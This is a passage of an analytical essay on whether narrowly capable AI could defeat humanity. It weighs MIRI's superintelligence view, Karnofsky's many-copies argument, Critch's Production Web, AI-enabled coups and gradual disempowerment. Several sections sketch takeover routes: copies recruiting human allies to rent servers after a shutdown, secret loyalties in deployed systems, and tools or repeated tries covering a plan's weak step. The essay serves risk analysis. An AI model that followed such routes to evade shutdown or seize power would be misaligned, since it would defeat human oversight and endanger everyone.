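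Some of the steps may also be impossible to work out by calculation alone. Solving the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for even a handful of atoms can take more bits of memory than there are atoms in the universe. Chemists therefore use approximations and run experiments to check whether they are good enough. An AI that wanted to build tiny factories would need a laboratory and a lot of time, and it would fail repeatedly along the way, which somebody might notice.

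This shows less than it seems to, because nobody needs an exact solution. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introductory essay on extinction from AI, lists protein structure among the things computers already predict far better than people. They do this without solving those equations exactly. But designing a factory that works the first time would take much more than predicting the shape of a protein.

The bullseye argument also relies on the claim that any AI will have flaws, since every person has mental flaws and every complex program has bugs. Developers find and remove the flaws that make a system worse at its job, but they have much less reason to find the others. Bobby Fischer was a world chess champion who believed wild conspiracy theories, which did not hurt his chess. An AI could be superb in its own field and have equally absurd beliefs about others, and to conquer the world it would have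 to act in many fields where nobody had trained or tested it.

A clever AI could try to find and correct its own flaws, but it would have to use the same flawed reasoning to do so. Suppose an AI starts out believing that a flat Earth is a trillion times more likely than a round one. It then finds evidence that is a million times more probable if the Earth is round. By Bayes' rule, the odds are still a million to one in favour of a flat Earth. The AI may find it easier to believe that someone faked the evidence, and after that, more evidence of the same kind will hardly change its mind.

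### Whether an AI's skills rise together

Companies will train their most valuable systems on much more than chess, because they want AI that can plan, persuade customers, defend computers, do research, control machinery and run large organisations. Running a multinational company has much more in common with taking over the world than playing chess does. As training covers more of the skills a takeover needs, fewer untrained fields remain in which a serious flaw could survive.

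Sceptics reply that people train in all of these fields too, and that nobody is among the best in every one. Suppose there are eight such fields, and that being among the best means being in the top one in a thousand. If skill in one field gave no clue to skill in another, the chance that a given person reached the top in all eight would be

(1/1,000)^8 = 1 in 10^24

and there would almost certainly be no such person alive. If the same people were at the top of every field, one person in a thousand would manage it, which is eight million people. Human abilities do tend to go together, but people also specialise, and sceptics think specialisation keeps the true figure very close to zero.

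Proponents of this view expect specialised AI systems to outperform a single general one. The world's best triathlete would lose a relay race against a champion swimmer, cyclist and runner, because the three sports suit different bodies and training for one takes time from the others. Similarly, the best AI might be a collection of specialised systems with a fairly modest program assigning the work. If that program rebelled, people could replace it and lose very little.

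The comparison with athletes may be misleading, though. People usually improve in one or two fields in a year, whereas a new general-purpose model is often better than its predecessor at nearly everything, as GPT-4 was compared with GPT-3. Sceptics answer that this is like a child growing from ten to twenty, and that specialisation matters more among adults.

The later evidence is mixed. Of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues scored, seven rose between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and none fell. This suggests that skills still rise together, though at different speeds. GPT-6 Astra's mix of gains and losses looks a little more like specialisation.

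Part of the disagreement disappears once it is clear whether an AI is being compared with humans or with other AIs. A sceptic can accept that one AI may come to outperform every human in all eight fields and still doubt that it will outperform every other AI. If an AI's power depends on how it compares with its rivals, a general system would have to contend with specialists that were better at each task. The danger would then come mainly from one group gaining a large lead over everybody else.

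Both sides of this exchange accept that an AI must be close to the best in every field that matters to conquer the world. If skills rise together, an AI that could do this will be broadly capable, and if they do not, no single AI will be able to do it. In either case, a limited system is not an existential threat. It would be one only if the shared assumption were false, either because a few great strengths were enough or because something else could make up for the skills it lacked.

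### Human ability in very large numbers

Holden Karnofsky thinks that AI could win without being better than people at anything in particular. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* he argues that a large enough population of AIs with roughly human skills could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, if the AIs worked together towards that end. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, an interview with him, summarise the idea as a takeover by AIs that are "no smarter than humans". (Karnofsky has since gone to work at Anthropic, as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* records.)

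His argument depends on training an AI being far more expensive than running it. He takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power human-like AI would need. Suppose that training the first such system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computers that trained it could then run it for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

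or about 300 million years. That is the same as running about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky points out that this is over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and somewhere between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on the same machines. Karnofsky thinks their numbers could quickly reach billions. The exact estimates do not matter much, because the starting number depends only on the ratio between the computing power needed to train the AI and the computing power needed to run a copy. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would still be about thirty million at the start.

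The most obvious objection is that people could turn the computers off. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to find a way around it, for example by recruiting human allies to rent servers for them. Another objection is that no single system could dominate, because many companies and governments would have AI. He replies that this balance of power does not help if the AIs side with one another against people.

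Karnofsky rejects the need for superintelligence, but his argument still assumes systems at about human level. Each copy in his example can do more or less anything that a person can do while working remotely from a computer. He writes that he is scared of something with humanity's basic abilities, "making plans, developing its own technology", that can outnumber people and command more resources. He thinks few things could bring civilisation down for good, since it has come through world wars without seeming very close to collapse.

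Copying an AI system does not give it abilities it lacks. In a workforce of 300 million people, those who cannot write software work alongside others who can. But if a model cannot learn from last week's mistakes, neither can any of its 300 million copies. The copies could do an enormous amount of whatever the model is good at, but if the plan needs a skill the model lacks, none of them could supply it.

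A limited system could threaten humanity by Karnofsky's route only if each copy did not need roughly the full range of human office skills. Either very large numbers of copies would have to make up for a missing skill, perhaps through trial and error, or different systems would have to cover one another's gaps. Karnofsky does not rule this out, since he argues that human-level ability in huge numbers would be enough without showing that anything less would fail.

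### MIRI and the superintelligence threshold

MIRI associates the lethal danger with an even higher level of ability. Its researchers find the phrase "human-level AI" unhelpful because they expect weak AIs to have a strange mixture of subhuman and superhuman skills and strong AIs to be well outside the human range. People who worry about limited AI also expect this mixture in weak AIs. But MIRI's research leadership is thinking of artificial superintelligence when it puts the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive response from governments. MIRI defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones.

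MIRI expects a superintelligence to win through technology. It imagines an AI at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times as fast as ordinary people. They would do about 190 years of thinking each week. Humanity fighting them would be like an eleventh-century army fighting a modern one.

Having to run experiments would slow down even very fast minds. A car that is a hundred times faster doesn't make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter, because traffic and shopping still take time. MIRI accepts this but thinks that very fast minds would find ways to run fewer tests. Engineers who design space probes already plan carefully and run cheap simulations because they can't risk many failures. A superintelligence could also work on very small machines or engineered microbes, which take much less time to test than a factory does.

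Stockfish, a chess program far better than any human, plans brilliantly, keeps pursuing a win whatever its opponent does, and changes its tactics when something blocks them. These abilities don't make it dangerous, because it has them only in chess. MIRI thinks a dangerous AI would need general skills for anticipating and getting around obstacles, which weaker systems lack, and would have to apply them persistently to a very wide range of problems. MIRI also thinks an AI's resistance to human interference may be only a nuisance while the AI is less intelligent than people, but becomes an enormous problem once the AI is smarter.

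MIRI calls lower levels of ability "passively safe", but its essay gives little argument for this. As examples of the more limited accidents that governments should prepare for, it lists bots that spread misinformation during a health emergency and AI systems that get stuck in loops and slow down the internet. The essay set out to explain the dangers of superintelligence, and its argument doesn't show that these are the worst things a weaker system could do.

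MIRI also has less reason to care about limited systems because it does not expect the limited stage to last. In Go, computers went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within about a year. If science and engineering go the same way, a period of weak and uneven AI might end before anyone learns much from it. The question of which abilities an AI would need to defeat humanity would then be less urgent, but still open.

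In MIRI's account, a superintelligence defeats humanity because it makes better weapons, which it can do because it is better than people at every part of the work. This assumes that a narrower system couldn't get such weapons. If a system that was brilliant at one science and mediocre at everything else could get a weapon that humanity couldn't defend against, then by MIRI's own account it would win too.

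### Ability and power

Ability may also matter less than everyone in the argument so far has assumed. Grace makes this case by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from the other side of the world. Very little of the intelligence behind Bob's power is his own. His power comes from the people who made discoveries and passed them on, and from the markets, laws and communications that let him use the results.

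If that is right, an AI gains very little by matching one human mind. Being twice as clever as anyone else would get it a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, but not technology that is twice as good. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States needed about a hundred thousand people and several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century. People who expect a slightly superhuman machine to invent a decisive weapon by itself should compare it with a whole society, not with one person.

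Grace also offers evidence that intelligence seems to bring little control. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. Americans with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a modest advantage. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world".

Parts of this argument are weak, because elephants have never tried to rule gnats, and laws stop people with high IQs from seizing whatever they can. Humanity as a whole did gain control over other animals, partly because of its intelligence, though mostly after people had learned to store and share knowledge. Grace's best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, so they might not be in Alice's position for long.

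Tasks also differ in how much room there is to improve on human performance. Nobody can be much better than a competent adult at noughts and crosses. The design of forks can hardly be improved, and the weather may be too chaotic for even a brilliant machine to forecast very far ahead. Grace expects more room for improvement in contests against an opponent and in work where thinking time is the main delay. She also thinks AI should be compared with people who have good AI tools of their own, since a machine that easily outperforms an unaided programmer may be only slightly better than a programmer with modern software.

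Grace makes one qualification that is especially important for limited systems, which is that many people working together cannot always match one more capable mind. Suppose the best human mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine. A machine that solves a ten is only slightly better than the best human, but it has overtaken all of human society, because a million people who can solve nines cannot together solve a ten. Most of her case depends on large achievements needing large numbers of people. Where an achievement depends on a few exceptional minds, a narrow AI could get ahead of everyone at once.

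The distinction between ability and power is also central to *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their summary, which calls intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" and replaces them with capability and power. They expect AI to keep advancing, but they think powerful AI will affect the world gradually, much as electricity did, because what a system is in a position to do depends on people and institutions as well as on its abilities.

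In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe four stages through which an advance in AI affects society. A company improves the model and turns it into a useful product, then users learn how to use it, and finally organisations and laws adapt. The last stage can take decades. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect an AI that improves its own design to become all-powerful, because a better design would not remove these external obstacles.

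Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will pull far ahead of people at most real tasks. They think human ability comes largely from tools, including AI, so better AI often makes people more able as well. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people using simple software at forecasting elections and other events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are specific enough for experiments to refute. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make humans as good as possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he was comparing AI with the human brain, while they were comparing it with people and their tools.

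Their argument about safety is mostly separate from this. They think that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Events could weaken this claim more than any of their others, because every AI that escapes from a test environment is evidence against it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, calls the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong". It also objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first but not stay gradual. That seems fair, since we would expect a slow start whether or not AI is a normal technology.

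Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction. They write that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the system. But institutions can remove such limits. A company can give an AI control of its servers, and an army can let one choose targets, whether or not the system is good at anything else. Grace also suggests that people might willingly hand power to persuasive machines that claim to be an oppressed minority.

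The argument therefore depends on the premise that institutions will keep deciding how much power an AI has, and will decide sensibly. This premise could fail if a system takes power that nobody gave it, which requires considerable skill at something like breaking into computers. It could also fail if people give the power away, which may require very little skill from the AI. An AI that is excellent at balancing an electricity grid and hopeless at everything else has no power over the grid until a company puts it in charge. After that, a mistake in another task could black out a country.

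## The case that people and other systems supply what a limited AI lacks

Besides power, people can give an AI a plan or a reason to attack, and one AI system can supply skills that another lacks. So even if defeating humanity takes a wide range of abilities, no single AI has to have them all.

### A person who supplies the plan

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand the world accurately enough to judge what they would gain from power over people. An AI with only the first property would have no plan to take over, but people can already plan and understand power. Its owner could choose its tasks, hide what it was doing and judge when to act.

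In Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips kills everyone because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain material it can use. Suppose instead that an AI is excellent at running factories but does not understand politics or people. It would not plan to kill anyone, but its owner might, and could have the factories make weapons that could kill everyone else.

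Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. People chose the target, gathered intelligence about the plant and planned the operation over several years. The case illustrates how people can supply the goals and plans that a capable tool lacks. It gives little support to the idea that such a partnership could endanger humanity, because the attackers had the resources of a state and damaged only part of one country's nuclear programme.

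Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* gives three examples that involve AI: an expert who uses a biological model to develop a new weapon, attackers who break into computers on a large scale, and amateurs who get help with a dirty bomb. It predicts that the first AI risks to whole societies will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre everywhere else. The article says that "a toddler with a gun can still be deadly," but a toddler with a gun kills very few people, and the user in the biological example is a trained expert with a plan. It also says that loss of control, unlike misuse, depends on AGI. It gives no argument for this, and Critch and Krueger's fast-copying machine is a possible exception.

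The user of an AI has to supply whatever skills it lacks. As an invented example, suppose that one person in ten million, or 800 people worldwide, would kill everybody if they could. If an AI designs a weapon but only one person in ten thousand has the skill to make and use it, the expected number of people with both the wish and the skill is 0.08, assuming that skill and ill will are unrelated. If the AI also guides the user through the purchases, the laboratory work and the release, so that one person in ten can manage, the expected number is 80. A broader AI is therefore more dangerous in human hands too, because it makes up for more of what the user lacks. Armies and intelligence agencies depend less on this help, since they already employ experts in most of the fields they need.

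In a sense, Carlsmith's argument already covers a person and an AI working together, because the pair has all three of the properties he describes. But the remedies differ from those for an AI acting alone. Governments can limit who has access to a dangerous model, and police can watch for the people, purchases and messages that an attack requires. These measures do little against an AI that forms its own plans inside a company's computers. Misuse could also become dangerous before anyone builds an AI that plans well for itself.

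### Ruling with machines instead of soldiers

Most people who want to use AI against the rest of humanity will probably want to rule people, not kill them. Rulers have always needed many helpers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. Soldiers and police can refuse an order or stand aside while somebody else overthrows the government. Replacing them with machines that obeyed every order would remove both checks.

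*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help people seize power. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. Developers could hide a secret loyalty in systems that armies and governments later adopt. Or a small group could keep for itself an AI that is unusually good at planning, designing weapons or breaking into computers. The paper is mainly about AI that matches or surpasses human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, not AI with a single great strength. But a leader could use different systems for different jobs. A system that identifies faces in a crowd would not also have to write laws, because the leader and a few helpers could coordinate it with the others.

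A coup of this kind would not make humanity extinct, since the rulers would be alive and would probably want subjects, though they would have less reason to keep them if machines did all the work. Whether the coup would be existential in the wider sense depends on how long the regime lasted. Dictatorships have ended because the dictator died, allies quarrelled, soldiers changed sides or foreign armies invaded. Obedient machines would not change sides, and they might help against invaders. The dictator would still grow old, and the allies could still fight over the succession. A forty-year dictatorship would be terrible, but humanity could recover from it. To make the loss permanent, the rulers would probably need control of the whole world and machines that kept enforcing their wishes after they died.

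A tool in human hands probably cannot be prepotent, because a unanimous humanity would include the tool's owner. If a dictator can switch off the machines, humanity as a whole can still stop them, so they aren't prepotent. But the other eight billion people cannot stop them without the dictator's consent. A permanent dictatorship could therefore be an existential catastrophe in the wider sense without any prepotent AI.

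The answer changes if the owner cannot undo the harm. If someone designs a pathogen with an AI's help and releases it, switching the AI off afterwards does not stop the pathogen. Critch and Krueger's report does not cover weapons that people develop with AI's help, although they accept that such weapons could pose global risks. The report includes cases in which people knowingly release an unsurvivable AI, for example when a military or terrorist group builds one, mistakenly hoping to control it and threaten particular enemies with it. In such a case, human intention matters only at the beginning, and the AI still needs enough ability to escape its owners and defeat everybody else.

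### Skills spread over many systems

People may also supply what an AI lacks without noticing. When a system finds a missing ability in another group's published algorithm, as in Critch and Krueger's example, no one team is responsible for the result. They call this class of risk uncoordinated development and compare it to carbon emissions, where each country follows its own economic interest and the damage comes from the total. They suggest that the world could similarly accumulate "AI pollution", a stock of public algorithms and hardware that could combine into something dangerous.

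Testing every combination of published tools would be very hard, since a hundred tools make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Nearly all would be useless, but a system that manages machine-learning projects might be well placed to find the few that work. Once it had the missing ability, though, the system might no longer be limited in any important way. The example therefore shows that a dangerous AI could come from parts that seemed safe separately, but not that an AI could defeat humanity while it still lacked a skill it needed to win.

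A war between two automated defence systems would require much less skill. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) describes two countries that each use AI to monitor the other's weapons. ("Multipolar" means having several powerful actors.) Each country sets its system to respond to an attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. One system malfunctions and raises a false alarm, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, people watch the screens under public orders to retaliate, and the false alarm has the same result.

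This is probably the least capable AI in any of these scenarios, since it only detects attacks, and does that badly. The weapons and the orders supply everything else. Critch's war scenario therefore makes a good case that a very limited AI could trigger a global catastrophe, but a weaker case for extinction, because even an all-out nuclear war might leave survivors in distant countries. Governments created most of the danger when they built the weapons and adopted the policy of answering threats with threats.

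People could also make an AI more dangerous by becoming weaker, which Critch and Krueger call human enfeeblement. If machines do most physical and mental work, people may lose the strength and judgement they gained from doing it. They might then mismanage hazardous technologies inherited from earlier generations. They might also become unable to control an AI that earlier generations could have controlled, so that the AI became prepotent without improving. A war that destroyed humanity's resources could have the same effect much faster.

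Enfeeblement seems more likely to worsen other dangers than to end humanity by itself. Critch and Krueger recommend tracking attention span, literacy, numeracy, working memory and social skills so that people can notice a decline. They add that most research on how the internet and other media affect health is observational, which makes it hard to establish cause and effect.

### How a machine economy could shut people out

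Critch and Krueger's most developed example of many systems acting together is economic. They imagine idealistic people setting up companies that run themselves, to make finance or manufacturing more open or efficient. Such companies might later move into mining, oil and forestry. If some group of them could maintain and expand an economy with no human help, people would have nothing to trade for influence over it. Critch's 2021 essay fills in the steps, in a story about what he calls the Production Web:

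1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language and planning. Software companies use it to build management assistants that study a firm's cash flow, work and messages and recommend decisions. Managers soon let the software direct their staff. Owners give up daily judgement here, but they can take it back.
2. Firms that keep human managers fall behind. An owner who dislikes the software can no longer refuse it without losing business, so resistance now requires agreement among many firms.
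3. Highly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade mostly with one another and with manufacturers that use robots. Together they can operate without supplies from anyone else. A boycott by outside firms would no longer stop them.
4. One firm develops an assistant that can do software engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these firms, who leave with generous retirement packages. Nobody can now slow the firms down by going on strike.
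5. Banks are too slow for the firms, which switch to digital currencies. Auditors lose the records that would have told them what the firms were doing.
6. Board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely keeping them happy. Goods are plentiful and cheap, so it is hard to prove harm in court, where competition law looks at the welfare of consumers.
7. Everyone eventually agrees that the firms' objectives threaten human survival. By then the factories are well defended, and people rely on them for basic needs. The firms no longer have to please anybody. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans die out.

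Critch tells the story in several ways to show that the details matter little. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate instead of being left behind, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. But some countries relax their rules to attract business, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. By then, governments could shut the firms down only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them.

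Critch calls this kind of pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to continue whichever people or machines carry out each part. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It doesn't matter who is in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. In the Production Web, competition keeps the process going, as the shared plan to eat does for the group, so changing one company or one AI would achieve little.

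The story ends with prepotent AI, at least if the whole network counts as one system, as Critch and Krueger's broad definition allows. But the network becomes prepotent quite late, when the factories can survive everyone's opposition. Before then, a government that faces civil war cannot act alone, but a unanimous humanity might still win, because it would include the people who depend on the firms.

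It is harder to say how limited the machines in the Production Web are. No single program has to manage, build, mine, trade and fight, but the network as a whole has to do all the work that keeps an industrial economy going, including repairs that nobody planned for. If software could do 999 of 1,000 essential jobs, the people who did the last one could still bring the factories to a halt. The machines therefore need nearly every ability between them.

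But workers might lose much of their influence before machines can do every job. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation, then collapse before it is complete. If millions of people compete for a few remaining jobs, an employer can easily replace anyone who objects. Workers could stop the factories only if they all refused to work at the same time, which is difficult when most of them need the money.

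### Owners, customers and governments

An obvious objection to Critch's story is that people own the firms in it. Shareholders can dismiss a manager, courts can enforce shareholders' rights, and a state can tax or close a company. If each automated manager served its shareholders' interests, it would presumably warn them that the air was becoming unbreathable and spend some of the firm's enormous wealth on keeping them alive. On this view, the story could happen only if somebody had failed to make the individual systems do what their owners want.

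A defender of the story can reply that owners may choose to give up control. Suppose an automated manager checks its decisions with the board at weekly meetings. The meetings take time, and a rival that holds them once a year wins more contracts. The board therefore tells the manager to act on its own, even after the manager warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board might prefer that all of them slow down, but a board that slowed down alone would lose contracts to its rivals. The manager has followed its instructions throughout, which is one reason aligning each system separately might not be enough.

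This explains how owners could lose track of their firms, but not why they would let the firms destroy them. People make reckless concessions to competitors when the harm is distant or uncertain, but they are much less likely to do so when they are running out of water. For the argument to work, either the damage must stay hidden or the owners' legal rights must become unenforceable before the danger is obvious. Critch tries to show how this could happen by describing cheap goods, missing records and well-defended factories. His account is coherent, but he offers no evidence about how likely it is.

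Firms also make money by giving people what they want. Kulveit and colleagues report that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, so a company that ignored consumers would lose most of its potential sales. But they argue that consumers have money mainly because they work. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of American output for over a century. They expect that if machines take over the work, this money will no longer go mainly to workers, and household spending will fall unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale.

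People could lose influence without becoming poorer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and consumers buy 70 of them. If production grows to 1,000 while consumers still buy 70, their share falls to 7%, and most firms mainly supply other firms. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, the more extreme form, machine-run firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to buy necessities, even though the economy looks rich. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes the same path from AI taking jobs to people being unable to afford what they need to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

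Competition between firms could make such protection expensive. If one company reinvests all its profits and grows by 10% a year, while another of the same initial size pays half its profits to its owners and grows by 5%, the first will be about ten times as large after fifty years. But investors normally want to spend their money eventually, and a government could tax both companies equally to support everyone. In a vastly richer economy, feeding and housing humanity might take only a small part of total output. The cost therefore seems less of an obstacle than the need for a state able and willing to collect the tax.

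Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can take such a state for granted. They note that governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and can be less accountable to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be similar, and if it paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The comparison shows that the risk is real, but many democracies already pay pensions to retired people, who still vote. The outcome probably depends on whether elections, courts and the security forces remain under human control.

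### Disempowerment and accumulated damage

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Krueger also co-wrote, extends the argument from the economy to culture and the state. Its central claim is that these systems serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems cannot function without them. For example, a king who starves his peasants loses the harvest he taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that didn't need people.

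Kulveit and colleagues' most unusual example comes from culture. An ideology that ruined its believers used to lose its means of spreading, but ideas that AI systems can pass to one another would not have this limit. They cite "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile character that emerged from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the harm was small. The example shows that a pattern can spread partly through machines, though people still did most of the sharing.

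Kulveit and colleagues do not expect the economy, culture and the state to protect one another reliably. Tobacco companies used their money to influence both governments and public attitudes for decades, and AI companies could do the same. No machine has to plan a takeover for this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently, and they count this as an existential catastrophe. They also think it could lead to extinction, since humans need a substantial share of the world's resources to live well.

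The argument assumes less AI ability than a sudden takeover would require, but still a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to become more competitive than people in "almost all societal functions". If AI could do only a quarter of human work, people would still be needed for the rest. The disempowerment they describe could come from many specialised systems without a sudden leap in ability, but the argument is mainly about systems that together cover most human skills.

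In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a danger that could come from much weaker systems. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission does little harm by itself. She contrasts it with the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligence, destroys humanity or its prospects.

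In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to develop pathogens, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For example, a population that trusts no source of news is harder to protect from an epidemic. None of these problems requires one AI to be good at everything, and she says her argument holds for AI with extreme abilities in particular fields as well as for AGI.

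The accumulative hypothesis depends heavily on how well society repairs itself. Suppose that AI causes three units of damage each year. If people repair only two, society weakens until it breaks, but if they repair all three, it can go on indefinitely. A list of possible harms isn't enough to tell us which will happen. A collapse would also damage the power stations and chip factories that AI needs, so the AI that caused it might stop working. Survivors could then have a chance to rebuild, unless the collapse had ruined something else they needed. AI well below human level could plausibly cause a global catastrophe through accumulated harm, but Kasirzadeh's further claim that the collapse could be irreversible needs more support.

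Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. leave out the people who would fight back. In their scenarios, he says, each effect strengthens the next, and nothing slows the process down. He finds this unrealistic because people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI will take everyone's job could lead to strikes, new laws or political movements long before that happens.

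The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and mentions citizens who resist surveillance, although in her account their resistance leads to more surveillance. But there is little in either work about successful resistance.

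Jedlička thinks major social conflict is possible, and he does not conclude that resistance would make the future safe. He uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people's expectations of advanced AI could cause before such AI exists. The timing of resistance also matters. In Critch's story, workers who object while the mines still employ them can close the mines by staying at home, but after robots have replaced them, they would have to get past the mines' defences.

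## Whether strength in some skills can make up for weakness in others

An AI might be excellent at nearly everything a plan requires and very bad at one thing. How dangerous it is then depends on whether its strengths can make up for that weakness. If they can, or if someone else can do the missing work, the AI may be nearly as dangerous as one with no weakness. Otherwise, the weakest skill limits the whole plan, and the AI's other skills add little to the danger.

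Suppose a plan has five steps, fails if any step fails, and the steps are independent. An AI has a 95% chance at four of them and a 5% chance at the other:

0.95^4 × 0.05 ≈ 4%

Making the AI perfect at the four steps it is already good at would raise the total only to 5%. But suppose hired people or other software lift the weak step to 60%:

0.95^4 × 0.60 ≈ 49%

The plan is now twelve times as likely to work, although the AI is no better than before. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how two people can study the same AI and disagree completely about the danger, because one judges the AI alone and the other includes everything it could use.

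The calculation also assumes that there is only one way to carry out the plan. An AI that can't talk a guard into opening a door may still be able to unlock it through a computer. A weak skill therefore limits the AI only if every workable version of the plan requires that skill.

### Averages and weakest links

Researchers have the same disagreement about how to score general intelligence. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to the plain average that Hendrycks and colleagues took of their ten ability scores, because it lets full marks in mathematics make up for a zero in memory. He thinks strength in one ability can't compensate so fully for weakness in another, since people with poor working memory also tend to reason and learn less well, and the weakest part of a complex machine often limits the whole machine.

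Fourati replaces the plain average with a family of averages:

AGI_p = ((s_1^p + s_2^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s_1 to s_n are the scores, and p sets how much a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, the result is the plain average. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more, and as p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. The table shows the results for the five-step example and for GPT-5, in per cent.

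| Scoring rule | AI alone | AI with help | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 77 | 88 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 53 | 87 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 21 | 85 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 5 | 60 | 0 |

By the plain average, GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI. By the harmonic mean it has not started, because it scored zero for storing long-term memories. Fourati's own measure averages the results for every p between −1 and 1, and gives GPT-5 24%, against 7% for GPT-4. (His plain average for GPT-5 is a point higher than the total given earlier.)

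The geometric mean for GPT-5 is somewhat doubtful because it depends largely on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero score makes the whole geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With 1% instead, GPT-5 would have scored about 39%. His broader point is safer. He imagines a version of GPT-5 whose memory storage score rises from 0 to 30% while everything else stays the same. The plain average rises by only three points, but the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%.

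These scores don't measure danger, and neither did the original total. To judge a particular threat, we have to list the skills the plan uses and ask whether anything else could supply the missing ones.

### Ways to fill a gap

Tools are often the easiest way to make up for a weakness. Developers already connect models to databases that supply facts the models lack, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers, lists this among the ways to reduce errors. Software can also make up for poor memory. On ARC-AGI-3, the interface did this for GPT-6 Astra by keeping its reasoning between moves. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) points out that written instructions such as recipes and checklists can also substitute for intelligence, since following a procedure takes much less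 intelligence than inventing one.

Running many copies of an AI helps when success is easy to recognise and failed tries do little harm to the plan. An AI that succeeds at a step one time in twenty needs about eighteen independent tries to raise its chance of success to 60%. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their tries are not fully independent. And if each failed try has a 10% chance of exposing the plan and ending it, the AI gets through the step only about 34% of the time, even with unlimited tries.

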